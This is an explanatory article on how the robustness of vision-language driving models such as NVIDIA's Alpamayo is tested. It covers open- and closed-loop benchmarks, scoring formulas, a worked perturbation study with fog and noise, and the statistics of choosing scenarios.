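# Measuring the robustness of large multimodal driving models: scenarios, perturbations, repeated trials and reporting

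## Driving models that see, reason and plan, and how they are tested

A driving model is a neural network that turns camera images into a plan for where the car should go over the next few seconds. Engineers now build many of these networks on top of a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and returns text. A driving VLM can describe a junction or answer a question about it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM with an added part that returns an action, which in a car is a planned path.

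A robustness test measures how much worse such a model drives when its input gets worse. The tester runs the model on many driving situations, or scenarios, with the original images, then runs it on the same scenarios with fog, darkness or sensor noise added, and compares the scores. The main difficulty is choosing the scenarios, the kinds of damage and the score.

### What goes in and what comes out

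NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are a convenient example because anyone can download their weights and the company documents their inputs closely. According to NVIDIA's August 2026 overview of the family, Alpamayo 1 takes four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds. It also takes the ego-motion history (the car's recent positions and headings) and an optional text command. From version 1.5 on, the text can also include navigation guidance, such as an instruction to turn left at the next junction.

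The model returns a short explanation and a path. NVIDIA calls the explanation a Chain of Causation because it should link something in the scene to a driving decision. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) give this example in *Lost in Fog*: "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead in the same lane." The path consists of 64 waypoints, which are the positions the car should occupy every tenth of a second for the next 6.4 seconds.

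Between input and output there are two networks. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the technical paper on the first model, NVIDIA's researchers treat the whole task as one sequence:

[camera images, ego-motion, explanation, path]

Each item depends on everything to its left, so the path depends on both the images and the explanation. A VLM produces the explanation word by word. A smaller network, the action expert, then starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values. A simple model of vehicle motion converts those pairs into waypoints, which keeps the path physically possible for a car.

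Randomness therefore comes from two sources, the VLM's sampling of words and the noise from which the path starts. The same images can produce different plans unless the tester fixes the random seed, the number that initializes the random number generator.

The Alpamayo family has grown quickly. Alpamayo 1 (previously named Alpamayo-R1) and Alpamayo 1.5 have 10 billion parameters each. The largest version has 34 billion and, according to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), was released on 4 August 2026. The newest driving model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has 2 billion parameters and runs on a computer inside the car. Briski (2026) presented it on 21 October in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*. The model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera image to path, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute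 and Latency Limits* (2026). The latest release in the family is a variant for humanoids and other robots, which NVIDIA (2026) added on 3 December.

Alpamayo 2 Edge writes an explanation only when the situation requires one. This saves computation on a quiet road but complicates robustness testing. A tester who wants to know whether fog changed the explanation needs a separate rule for handling runs that have none.

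### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test scores the model's plan, but the plan does not change what the model sees next. These tests usually use a recorded drive. If the plan would take the car half a metre towards the kerb, the next image still comes from where the human driver was, so the error does not carry over into later steps.

In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. If the simulated car moves half a metre towards the kerb, the simulator draws the next image from that position, and the model either recovers or drifts further. This takes far more computing, and the images are artificial.

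*Alpamayo-R1* reports both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Compared with a version that outputs only a path, the reasoning model planned up to 12% more accurately on hard cases in open-loop tests and left the road 35% less often in closed-loop simulation. The two percentages measure different things, and the second can't be calculated from the first.

Researchers have mostly tested driving VLMs that output only text in open loop, by asking them a fixed list of questions about recorded scenes. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bench2Drive-VL* that these questions miss the states a car reaches after its own mistakes, because human drivers rarely get into those states.

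### Three scores

**Average displacement error (ADE)** is the mean distance between the planned path and the path the recorded driver took:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖planned position at step t − recorded position at step t‖

T is the number of waypoints, 64 for Alpamayo, and the sum runs over all of them. A lower ADE is better. For example, a plan with three waypoints that lie 0, 1 and 2 metres from the recorded ones has an ADE of (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 metre.

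Many papers instead report minADE₆, for which the model proposes six paths and only the one closest to the recording counts. A minADE₆ is therefore never higher than the average ADE of the same six paths, and the two metrics are not directly comparable. Results also depend on the text input. In *Alpamayo-R1*, a version with half a billion parameters had a minADE₆ of 0.955 metres over six seconds without the route in its input, while a version trained and tested with the route had a minADE₆ of 0.794 metres.

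ADE treats the human driver's path as the only right answer. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) uses a recorded drive at 100 km/h to show why this is a problem. A plan that stays in its lane at 70 km/h has an ADE of 18.75 metres, while one that keeps up the speed but swerves 1.8 metres, off the road or into oncoming traffic, has an ADE of 0.90 metres.

**The PDM Score (PDMS)** drops the comparison with the recorded path. It takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same scoring function. As *NAVSIM* (2024) defines it, two gates multiply a weighted average:

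PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC (no collisions) is 1 if the car causes none, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it does not. The average has three terms. Ego progress (EP) is the distance covered as a share of what a safe planner could have covered. Time to collision (TTC) is 1 if the car keeps a safe margin and 0 if it does not. Comfort (C) depends on acceleration and jerk. The formula gives a number from 0 to 1, which most papers multiply by 100.

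A plan that hits nothing, stays on the road, keeps its safety margins, gives a comfortable ride and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917, or 91.7. If the same plan hits a static object, the score halves to 45.8. If it leaves the drivable area, the score is 0 regardless of how it does on the other measures. On a simplified version of this score, KE:SAI's slow plan gets 0.70 and the swerve gets 0.

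**The driving score** belongs to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and covers a whole route:

driving score = route completion (in %) × infraction penalty

The penalty starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. Under the current rules, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, it equals 1/(1 + the sum of the infractions' coefficients). Hitting a pedestrian has a coefficient of 1.0, hitting a vehicle 0.70 and running a red light 0.40. A car that covers 80% of its route, runs one red light and hits one vehicle scores 80 × 1/(1 + 0.40 + 0.70) = 38.1. The benchmark's result is the mean score over all routes.

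Under the older rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the score by a fixed factor, such as 0.70 for running a red light and 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. A car that completes 80% of the route, runs one red light and hits one vehicle scores 80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 33.6. In its March 2025 notice of the rule change, CARLA advised against comparing results across the two versions. It changed the rules because teams had found they could score higher by stopping early. For example, a car that hits one vehicle in every fifth of the route scores 14.4 under the older rules if it stops at 40% of the route, but only 7.8 if it finishes. Under the new rules, it scores 16.7 if it stops there and 22.2 if it finishes.

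### The test beds

Five collections of scenarios, or simulators to run them in, recur in the literature on these models.

nuScenes is a set of 1,000 recorded scenes of about 20 seconds each, from Boston and Singapore. Its makers intended it for perception tasks such as detecting objects, and it has no official planning score, so research groups wrote their own versions of ADE and got results that do not quite match. Tests on it are open loop.

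NAVSIM also uses recorded drives but scores plans with PDMS. To compute the score, it simulates four seconds of driving along one plan from the model, while other road users move as they did in the recording. The model receives no new images during the simulation, so the test is open loop. The standard test split has about 12,000 samples, selected to exclude scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading.

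Bench2Drive runs closed-loop tests in CARLA. CARLA's official routes are 7 to 10 kilometres long and so full of hazards that most models score near the bottom and are hard to tell apart. Bench2Drive replaces them with 220 short routes, each built around a single situation, and reports the driving score and the share of routes completed cleanly.

HUGSIM is a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets in 3D from recordings, including some from nuScenes. It can then render a near-photographic camera view from wherever the model has steered the car, whereas CARLA's streets are entirely computer graphics.

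AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, also runs closed loop on reconstructed streets. In 2026, KE:SAI, NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab are using it for a public challenge with thousands of undisclosed scenes from ten countries. An entry must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every tenth of a second.

### A robustness test as a grid of trials

A robustness test on any of these test beds runs M models on S scenarios under K perturbation conditions and one clean condition, which is the baseline for comparison. Each perturbation condition is one defined change to the input at one stated strength, so light fog and dense fog count as two. The tester may also run every combination R times with different random seeds. A trial is one run of one model on one scenario under one condition with one seed, so the full test has M × S × (K + 1) × R trials. The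 table shows this calculation for an invented test and for the study of Alpamayo 1 in *Lost in Fog*.

| Symbol | What it counts | Invented test | Priyadershi and Frtunikj |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Models | 2 | 1 |
| S | Scenarios | 500 | 1,996 |
| K + 1 | Perturbation conditions, plus the clean one | 6 + 1 | 8 + 1 |
| R | Runs of each combination, one seed per run | 3 | 1 |
| M × S × (K + 1) × R | Trials | 21,000 | 17,964 |

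Because the counts multiply, raising one leaves less computing time for the others. The 21,000 trials of the invented test would also be enough for 1,500 scenarios run once each, or for 500 scenarios run once under each of twenty conditions plus the clean one. The trial count also doesn't show how much more computing a closed-loop trial needs than an open-loop one. An open-loop trial usually needs one plan, while a closed-loop trial on a 20-second scene, with ten plans a second, needs 200.

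Anyone who sets up such a grid has to decide, among other things, how many scenarios to use and which conditions to test. The test beds offer no standard number of scenarios. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, while NAVSIM's test split has about 12,000 samples. For the conditions, three kinds of perturbation at five strengths each already give K = 15, without counting combinations such as fog and darkness.

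NVIDIA's overview gives Alpamayo 1.5 an AlpaSim score of 1.37 ± 0.10 and Alpamayo 2 Super a score of 1.50 ± 0.13. The ranges overlap, but a reader who saw only 1.37 and 1.50 would probably conclude that the larger model is clearly better.

It seems that testers should report at least the version of the score and the exact number of scenarios. The figures for Alpamayo 2 Super are based on 913 closed-loop scenarios and 1,434 open-loop samples, but NVIDIA found a widely syndicated article that put the numbers at 910 and 937.

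## A worked case: one model, 1,996 scenarios and about 18,000 trials

Priyadershi and Frtunikj, both of NVIDIA, published *Lost in Fog* in May 2026 in the workshop proceedings of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. They wanted to know how much worse a driving model plans when its cameras degrade, and whether a change in its written explanation reveals the problem.

### The design

They tested Alpamayo 1. Its VLM has 8.2 billion parameters and its action expert 2.3 billion, according to the model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025). The scenarios were 1,996 real driving clips from NVIDIA's public PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The model planned once on each clip with clean images and once under each of eight conditions:

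- Gaussian noise, which adds a random value to every pixel, with a standard deviation (σ) of 10, 30, 50 or 70
- darkening to 0.4 times the original brightness, or brightening to 1.6 times
- light fog (α = 0.3) or heavy fog (α = 0.7)

That makes 15,968 perturbed trials, or 1,996 × 9 = 17,964 with the clean ones, which the paper rounds to 18,000. The trials ran on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, on which the model needs 8 to 15 seconds per frame. At that speed the whole grid takes 40 to 75 hours.

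The sampling temperature, which controls how often the VLM picks a word other than the most likely one, was 0.6. All trials used the same random seed, so the study can't show how much the results depend on the seed.

The study used natural perturbations rather than adversarial ones, which an attacker designs to fool the model, because it was concerned with the sensor degradation that cars meet on real roads. Each family imitates a different fault. Noise arises when the sensor is read out, bad brightness comes from the exposure, and fog lies between the camera and the scene. All cameras received the same perturbation at once. The car's motion history stayed intact, so the model still had a good record of the car's speed and heading when the road was barely visible in the images.

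For each perturbed trial, the authors recorded the ADE, the deviation between the perturbed plan and the clean plan for the same clip, and whether the explanation had changed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj explain in *When and How Severely* (2026), their follow-up on the same data, that the deviation aggregates the displacement over all 64 waypoints. A deviation of 20 metres therefore doesn't mean that the car would end up 20 metres from where it would otherwise have gone, and the figure is not comparable with an ADE. If the deviation were the average distance between the two plans' waypoints, its mean could not exceed the sum of the plans' mean ADEs, which is a little over 4 metres here, but the mean deviation over all perturbed trials is 10.2 metres.

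### What the perturbations did

The mean ADE rose from 2.00 metres on clean images to 2.30 metres under the heaviest noise, an increase of 15%. Darkness added only 0.05 metres (p = 0.058). If darkness had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 6% of the time.

The explanations and plans were much less stable than one would expect from these averages. The percentages in the table follow from the detection rates reported for each condition. The ratio is the mean deviation of trials with a changed explanation divided by that of trials with an unchanged one. The last column is the correlation between the change in explanation and the deviation across the 1,996 clips.

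| Condition | Explanations changed | Plans that moved more than 5 m | Ratio of deviations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | 18% | 19% | 12.8 | 0.64 |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 35% | 49% | 4.6 | 0.50 |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 45% | 61% | 3.2 | 0.44 |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 53% | 71% | 2.7 | 0.38 |
| Darkness | 39% | 52% | 4.1 | 0.48 |
| Brightness | 32% | 35% | 7.5 | 0.56 |
| Light fog | 17% | 18% | 13.5 | 0.64 |
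| Heavy fog | 34% | 47% | 4.5 | 0.50 |

All eight correlations have p-values below 10⁻⁷⁰. Darkness was unusual because it changed 39% of the explanations and moved half of the plans by more than 5 metres but hardly raised the mean ADE. The paper suggests that the motion history kept the path near its usual course. A plan can also move a long way without getting worse, because the clean plan was already 2 metres off the human driver's path on average and a different plan may be no further away.

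Some clips were far more fragile than others. According to the follow-up by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, the explanation did not change under any of the eight conditions in 26.5% of clips, and it changed under all eight in 2.5%. If the changes had been independent and occurred at the rates in the table, about 3% of clips would have kept the same explanation throughout, and almost none would have changed under all eight conditions. The 15,968 perturbed trials therefore provide less information than 15,968 separate clips would.

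*Lost in Fog* also breaks the results down by driving situation. ADE rose most in trials at stop signals (by up to 0.36 metres), followed by trials behind another vehicle (0.34 metres). The paper concludes that the model is most brittle where it performs best, because following a vehicle had the lowest clean ADE, 1.75 metres. The follow-up's table of clean results doesn't support this, since it gives lower ADEs for lane keeping (1.31 metres) and passing (1.54 metres), and ADE for passing rose by only 0.14 metres under heavy noise.

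### When the explanation changes

The study's main finding is that the planned path moved much further when the model's explanation changed. The plan moved 21.8 metres on average in the 5,443 trials where the explanation changed, 5.3 times as far as the 4.1 metres in the 10,525 trials where it stayed the same. The medians, 15.4 and 2.2 metres, differ by a larger factor of about 7, so a few extreme trials can't account for the gap.

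In one example, the model's explanation for the clean images reads "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead." With perturbed images, the model writes that it will keep its lane because nothing needs attention. It fails to account for the car in front and omits the braking needed to follow it safely.

Across the eight conditions, the reported correlation between the share of changed explanations and the mean deviation is 0.99. Across the 15,968 individual trials, the reported correlation between whether the explanation changed (coded as 1 or 0) and the deviation is 0.53.

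Both numbers are correct, and the gap between them has a simple explanation. The mean deviation in any condition is

mean deviation = c × D₁ + (1 − c) × D₀

where c is the share of explanations that changed, D₁ is the mean deviation of the trials in which they changed, and D₀ is the mean deviation of the rest. For the heaviest noise this gives 0.53 × 23.3 + 0.47 × 8.6, or about 16 metres. For brightness it gives 0.32 × 21.0 + 0.68 × 2.8, or about 9 metres. If D₁ and D₀ were the same in every condition, with D₁ the larger, the eight averages would lie exactly on a straight line and the correlation would be 1, however widely the single trials scattered around their means. D₁ does stay fairly constant, and D₀ tends to rise with the strength of the perturbation, so a value near 1 is almost built in once changed explanations go with larger deviations at all.

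*The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* recounts how Robinson demonstrated this effect in 1950, showing that correlations between group averages can differ markedly from correlations between individuals. Epidemiologists use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of treating a group correlation as an individual one.

For a single drive, the relevant correlation is 0.53. Its square is 0.28, so whether the explanation changed accounts for 28% of the variance in how far the plan moved. The 0.99 correlation could help an engineer rank conditions, for instance to find out which kind of fog needs more training data, but it is based on only eight points.

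The paper also tested the change as an alarm, counting a plan as unsafe if it moved more than 5 metres, a threshold chosen for the study. The alarm caught 65% of the unsafe plans and went off for 10% of the safe ones. When it went off, the plan was unsafe 83% of the time. It worked best when the images were only slightly damaged. With noise of σ = 10, it caught 79% of unsafe plans and raised a false alarm on 4% of safe ones, while with σ = 70 the figures were 63% and 27%. The paper's hypothesis is that when the images are unclear, the language part of the model falls back on phrases that are common in driving and keeps producing fluent sentences while the path goes wrong.

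A car on the road could not use this alarm as it stands, because it would have no clean copy of the images to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose, but did not test, comparing explanations from one frame to the next or training a small classifier to recognise explanations that go with large deviations.

### Does exact matching count harmless rewording?

An explanation counts as changed if its text differs at all from the clean one. This rule is easy to reproduce, but it could count a harmless rewording as a new decision. The paper treats pure paraphrases as negligible because 98.9% of the changed explanations contain a different action word or refer to a different object.

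Their follow-up makes this harder to accept. It finds that 71% of the changed explanations keep the same category of action, and it describes these changes as surface rewrites. Both counts can be right, because replacing one word for braking with another changes an action word but not the action, and an explanation may cite a different car as the reason for the same action. If so, the 98.9% is weak evidence of how often the model's decision changed.

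Measuring how much of the text changed doesn't solve the problem, because word overlap and deviation had a correlation of −0.027 among the changed explanations in the follow-up. The plans deviated about as much whether the model rewrote the whole sentence or replaced part of it. A measure that compares meanings might separate paraphrases from new decisions, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj leave that comparison to future work.

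### Does the explanation cause the path?

A wrong explanation could lead the action expert to a wrong path, or damaged images could spoil both outputs separately. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is correlational and that both parts of the model may depend on the same earlier processing.

Other work on the Alpamayo family gives reason to doubt the link between a model's explanations and its planned paths. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed and whether they fitted the scene. The later version often planned better even when its explanation was no better, or was worse, and the researchers call the link between explanation and planning quality weak and inconclusive. In *Alpamayo-R1*,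 a rule-based check found that explanation and path agreed in only 62% of cases before reinforcement learning. Rewarding only good explanations lowered the figure to 53%, but rewarding agreement as well raised it to 85%.

Foutter and colleagues describe a causal test that would overwrite the explanation while keeping the images fixed, for example by replacing "keep lane" with "turn right", and check whether the path turns right. *Lost in Fog* does not include this test, but it does compare the model's planning with and without its written explanation. The mean ADEs, in metres, were as follows.

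| Condition | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.01 | 2.31 |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.02 | 2.25 |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 1.97 | 2.34 |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.10 | 2.42 |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.23 | 2.53 |
| Darkness | 2.04 | 2.37 |
| Brightness | 2.03 | 2.26 |
| Light fog | 2.02 | 2.22 |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 2.34 |

The model planned better with the explanation in all nine conditions, by 11.8% on average, with every p-value below 0.0001. The benefit for a single clip is much less certain, because the mean improvement was only 0.28 metres and the standardised effect of 0.14 implies a standard deviation of about 2 metres across clips. The improvement was largest for lane changes (0.91 metres) and smallest for simple lane keeping.

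The comparison has a confound, however. The authors switched the explanation off by lowering the limit on generated tokens, the words or pieces of words that the VLM writes, from 512 to 1. The model had learned to plan after a complete explanation, but now had only the first token of one. Some or all of the 11.8% could therefore be damage from cutting the explanation short, rather than a benefit of reasoning.

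*Alpamayo-R1* avoids this by training a separate model that never writes explanations, and its 12% gain on hard cases is measured against that model. On ordinary cases the gain was only 4.8% with the route in the input and 1.6% without it. In *Lost in Fog*, the gain on clean images was 13%, across clips that included a lot of ordinary lane keeping. The two studies used different metrics and models of different sizes, but the contrast suggests that the token limit accounts for a good part of the difference.

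### Filters that did not help

The study then tested six standard filters for repairing the images before they reached the model: Gaussian and median smoothing, each with a 3 × 3 and a 5 × 5 window; bilateral smoothing, which is designed to preserve edges; and JPEG compression. Bilateral smoothing worked best, reducing the mean deviation of about 22 metres by 0.7 metres. None of the improvements was statistically significant after a correction for testing several filters.

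*Lost in Fog* reports that the filters reduced the deviation by 9.8 metres where it had been above 30 metres and increased it by 7.9 metres where it had been below 10. The paper concludes that a car should filter its images only when the damage is severe. The numbers probably don't support this, because regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Trials selected for an unusually large or small deviation will tend to be closer to the average the next time, even if the filter only changes the outcomes at random. Grouping the trials by something other than the outcome, such as the strength of the noise, could have ruled this out.

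### The limits that the authors state

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested one model and leave open whether the results carry over to other architectures. Because the test was open loop, they could not count collisions or road departures. They name closed-loop simulation as the next step.

The perturbations were synthetic, and the software applied them to each frame independently. In real fog or with a failing sensor, the distortion in one frame resembles that in the next. Real cameras also add distortions, such as those from a rolling shutter, which records an image line by line. The follow-up also lists dropped frames and delayed images as untested faults.

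The paper describes the loss of accuracy under noise as approximately linear, with an R² of 0.957, but it tested only four noise levels and notes that more could strengthen or refute the claim. Such a fit is fragile. In the paper's own comparison, a straight line through the four ADEs with explanation in the table above has an R² of only about 0.75, largely because the model did slightly better at σ = 30 than at σ = 10.

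## Scenarios: what counts as one, and how many are enough

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested Alpamayo 1 on 1,996 scenarios, and NAVSIM's standard test split has about 12,000. That doesn't make the NAVSIM split six times as informative, because the two numbers count different things. A published number of scenarios may refer to any of these units:

- A frame is what the cameras record at one instant. Open-loop tests often turn a frame and a second or two of history into one sample.
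- A clip, which some datasets call a scene, is a continuous recording, typically 5 to 20 seconds long.
- A log is one continuous recorded drive, from which a tester can cut many clips and frames.
- A route is a path through a simulated town, with a start, a destination and other traffic.
- A scenario type is a kind of situation, such as a car cutting in, and can occur on many routes.

The choice of unit can change the count by a factor of 40 or more. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames from only 150 scenes (*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2025). NAVSIM's test split, navtest, has 12,146 samples from 136 logs (Fu, Guo and colleagues, *GWMDriveVLA*, 2026). NavHard, a more difficult NAVSIM test, has 5,912 observations. Of these, 450 are recorded scenes, and the other 5,462 are synthetic views from places near where the human driver was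 four seconds later (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, *VLG-Drive*, 2026).

| Suite | Published count | Unit | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes validation | 6,019 | Frames | 150 scenes of about 20 s |
| NAVSIM navtest | 12,146 | Frames with a short history | 136 logs |
| NAVSIM NavHard | 5,912 | Recorded and synthetic observations | 450 recorded scenes |
| Bench2Drive | 220 | Routes of about 150 m | 44 types, 5 routes each |
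| Fail2Drive | 200 | Routes | 100 pairs, 17 new types |
| HUGSIM | 436 | Drives on reconstructed streets | 4 source datasets, 4 difficulty levels |
| AlpaSim challenge, nuPlan track | 1,000 | Hidden scenes of about 5 s | Undisclosed |

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) places the five routes of each type in different towns and weather. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) pairs each ordinary route with a changed one, so its 200 routes give 100 measurements of the drop in performance between the two. Even a well-defined count can vary between studies. HUGSIM has 436 public scenarios, but Zhang and colleagues report results on 420.

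### The effective number of scenarios

Samples from one log share a driver, a city, the weather and often the same street. A model that misjudges one frame will probably misjudge the next, so the second frame adds little information. The effective number of scenarios is the number of independent scenarios that would pin down the average score equally well:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of samples, m is the number of samples per log, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two samples from the same log. If ρ is 0, the effective number is n, as it would be for independent samples. If ρ is 1, all samples from a log get the same score and the effective number is n/m, the number of logs.

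The formula comes from the variance of an average. With n independent samples of variance σ², the average has a variance of σ²/n. When samples are correlated, each one also has a covariance of ρσ² with the m − 1 others in its log, which raises the variance to

(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective number is the n that would give this variance without correlation. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies the same expression to people comparing chatbots' answers.

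Navtest has 12,146 samples from 136 logs, or about 89 per log. If ρ is 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 88 × 0.05 = 5.4, which leaves about 2,240 effective scenarios. The 0.05 is an assumption, and the effective number would be about 6,450 if ρ were 0.01 and about 650 if it were 0.2. The correlation can also differ between scores, so the same suite may be large enough to measure comfort but too small to measure collisions.

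Sampling more frames from the same logs hardly helps. If ρ is 0.05, doubling the samples per log would raise navtest's effective number from 2,240 to only 2,460, while doubling the number of logs would double it. With the current 136 logs, it can't exceed 136/0.05 = 2,720, however many frames are sampled.

The problem is worse when the logs are few. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* describes the planner with which Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) won the nuPlan track of the AlpaSim challenge. They validated their planner on 3,625 scenes from only 21 recording sessions. At the same assumed ρ, the effective number of scenes is about 380. To account for this, Shu and colleagues resampled whole sessions for their confidence intervals, and Fu and colleagues did the same with navtest's logs.

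The formula also applies to the eight conditions on each clip in *Lost in Fog*. In their follow-up, Priyadershi and Frtunikj report a correlation of 0.35 between these conditions. For an average over all conditions, the 15,968 perturbed trials are therefore equivalent to about 4,630 independent trials, or 15,968/(1 + 7 × 0.35).

### Typical driving or hard cases

A tester can sample scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, to estimate how well the model handles ordinary driving, or deliberately select hard ones, to estimate how well it handles one kind of difficulty. The failure rate on the selected scenarios does not estimate the failure rate on the road.

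The argument for selecting scenarios is that most driving is too easy to reveal much. Jia and colleagues note that in about 75% of nuScenes, the car only has to keep going straight. In *NAVSIM*, an agent that only held its speed and heading had a PDMS of 79 on unfiltered recordings, against 91 for human drivers. The benchmark then excluded every scene in which this agent scored above 80 and every scene in which the human scored below 80. The agent's score fell to 22 and the human score rose to 95, widening the gap from 12 points to 73. Some of that change is automatic, because the filter used the same scores.

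How testers choose the hard scenes also matters. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) draws 150 of AlpaSim's 913 public scenes at random, then takes the 100 hardest of the rest, ranked by a score computed from the human driver's motion. No model's output affects the ranking, so it favours no model. But the score emphasises speed and turning and doesn't explicitly account for collision risk, so a slow street full of pedestrians could rank as easy.

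Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a riskier approach in *ROSE-Drive*, which adds driving skills and safety checks to an existing driving model, AutoMoT. To find out which parts of the system mattered, they used 62 Bench2Drive routes, one for each of the 44 types and 18 more on which AutoMoT did poorly. On these routes, AutoMoT had a driving score of 83.7 and the full system 99.8. On all 220 routes, AutoMoT scored 89.7. Some of its failures on the 18 extra routes may have been bad luck, and almost any alternative would look better on routes chosen because AutoMoT had failed there.

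The mix of difficulties also affects the average. In *HUGSIM* (2024), the medium level puts a stationary, slow or suddenly braking car in front of the model, the hard level includes reversing cars and an oncoming driver who tries to hit it, and the extreme level makes such attacks more frequent. *PlanWAM* (2026) lists 80 easy, 157 medium, 96 hard and 103 extreme scenarios. The overall score is the mean over all 436, so the medium level has 36% of the weight.

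The choice of weighting can change which model wins. Suppose model A scores 60, 50, 20 and 20 on the four levels and model B scores 70, 40, 25 and 20. Model A wins by 38.1 to 37.5 if every scenario counts equally, but model B wins by 38.8 to 37.5 if every level counts equally.

A tester can still use a selected suite to estimate the failure rate on the road if they know how common each category is in traffic. For example, suppose left turns across traffic make up 20% of a suite but only 2% of driving, and a model fails on 10% of these turns and 1% of everything else. It fails on 2.8% of the suite, but its estimated failure rate in ordinary driving is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.2%.

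A filter can't select an event that the recordings don't contain. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which presents Waymo's dataset of rare events, gives this as a reason to collect them on purpose. Its examples include a scooter falling in front of the car and a flock of birds on the road.

### Small categories

Testers often break results down by category, and some categories can be very small. In *Lost in Fog*, they range from 475 clips of following a vehicle to 14 clips of left turns.

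A rough calculation shows why 14 clips are too few. The heaviest noise raised the ADE by an average of 0.30 metres over all 1,996 clips. The p-value that Priyadershi and Frtunikj report implies that this rise had a standard deviation of about 1.6 metres across clips. With 14 clips, the standard error would be 1.6/√14, or 0.43 metres, which is larger than the average rise. A 95% interval of ±0.30 metres requires about 110 clips, so the paper's rule of analysing only categories with at least 100 clips is sensible.

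Their follow-up lowers the minimum to 30 clips. For each category, they look for the strongest noise at which the mean ADE stays within 15% of its clean value. The 40 right-turn clips meet this minimum, but their ADE was lower with noise than without, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute to the small sample. They still list right turns among the four categories that tolerate the strongest noise tested, a result that held in 97.5% of bootstrap resamples. A bootstrap only redraws the same 40 clips, so it can't correct for clips that happen to be unusual.

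The follow-up has seven clips of nudging to the right, with a 95% interval for the tolerable noise from σ = 30 to σ = 70, and treats the result as a pilot finding. Lane keeping has 213 clips, yet its interval runs from σ = 10 to σ = 70, the whole range tested. Estimating a threshold like this seems to take far more clips than estimating a mean.

The two papers also give different sources for the categories. *Lost in Fog* derives them from the clean explanations, while the follow-up attributes them to the dataset's metadata, even though its counts are the same for the six categories that both papers list. If the labels depend on the tested model's own explanations, testing another model could put the same clips in different categories, and the two models' results by category would not be comparable.

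Bench2Drive has a similar limit by design, because it has five routes per scenario type and a single route therefore changes a type's success rate by 20 percentage points. For this reason, Jia and colleagues also group the 44 types into five broader skills, such as merging and overtaking.

### When nothing fails

A model that fails on none of n independent scenarios may still have a failure rate above zero. If its true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

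(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With no failures, the bound is 1.4% for 220 routes and 0.15% for 1,996 clips. For navtest, the bound is 0.13% using the effective number of 2,240, more than five times the 0.025% calculated from the raw count. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

These rates are very high by the standards of road safety. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to automated cars. Traffic in the United States causes about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. To show the same for reported crashes of any kind, it would still have to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash.

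Shu and colleagues' 3,625 validation scenes cover about 84 kilometres, and their final planner caused seven collisions in them. Researchers can use a suite of this size to compare planners and find common faults, but not to show that a planner is as safe as a human driver. The 3/n bound also applies only to situations like those in the suite, so a model that never fails on 1,996 clear-weather clips could still fail often in snow.

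Another drawback of planning for exactly zero failures is that a good model may fail the test by chance. About 3,000 scenarios without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted value, has only a 22% chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure.

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) chooses sample sizes that give a sufficiently good system at least an 80% chance of passing. It also splits the failure rate into the number of obstacles per kilometre and how often the perception system fails on an obstacle, which are both easier to measure. This makes the number of scenarios manageable, but the result covers only perception failures.

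Failures on real roads are hard to count because human reviewers often have to find them in long recordings. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) develops confidence intervals that account for incomplete review.

### Searching for failures

If failures are rare, a tester who draws scenarios at random spends nearly all of the computing time on scenarios the model handles correctly. The tester can instead search for failures directly.

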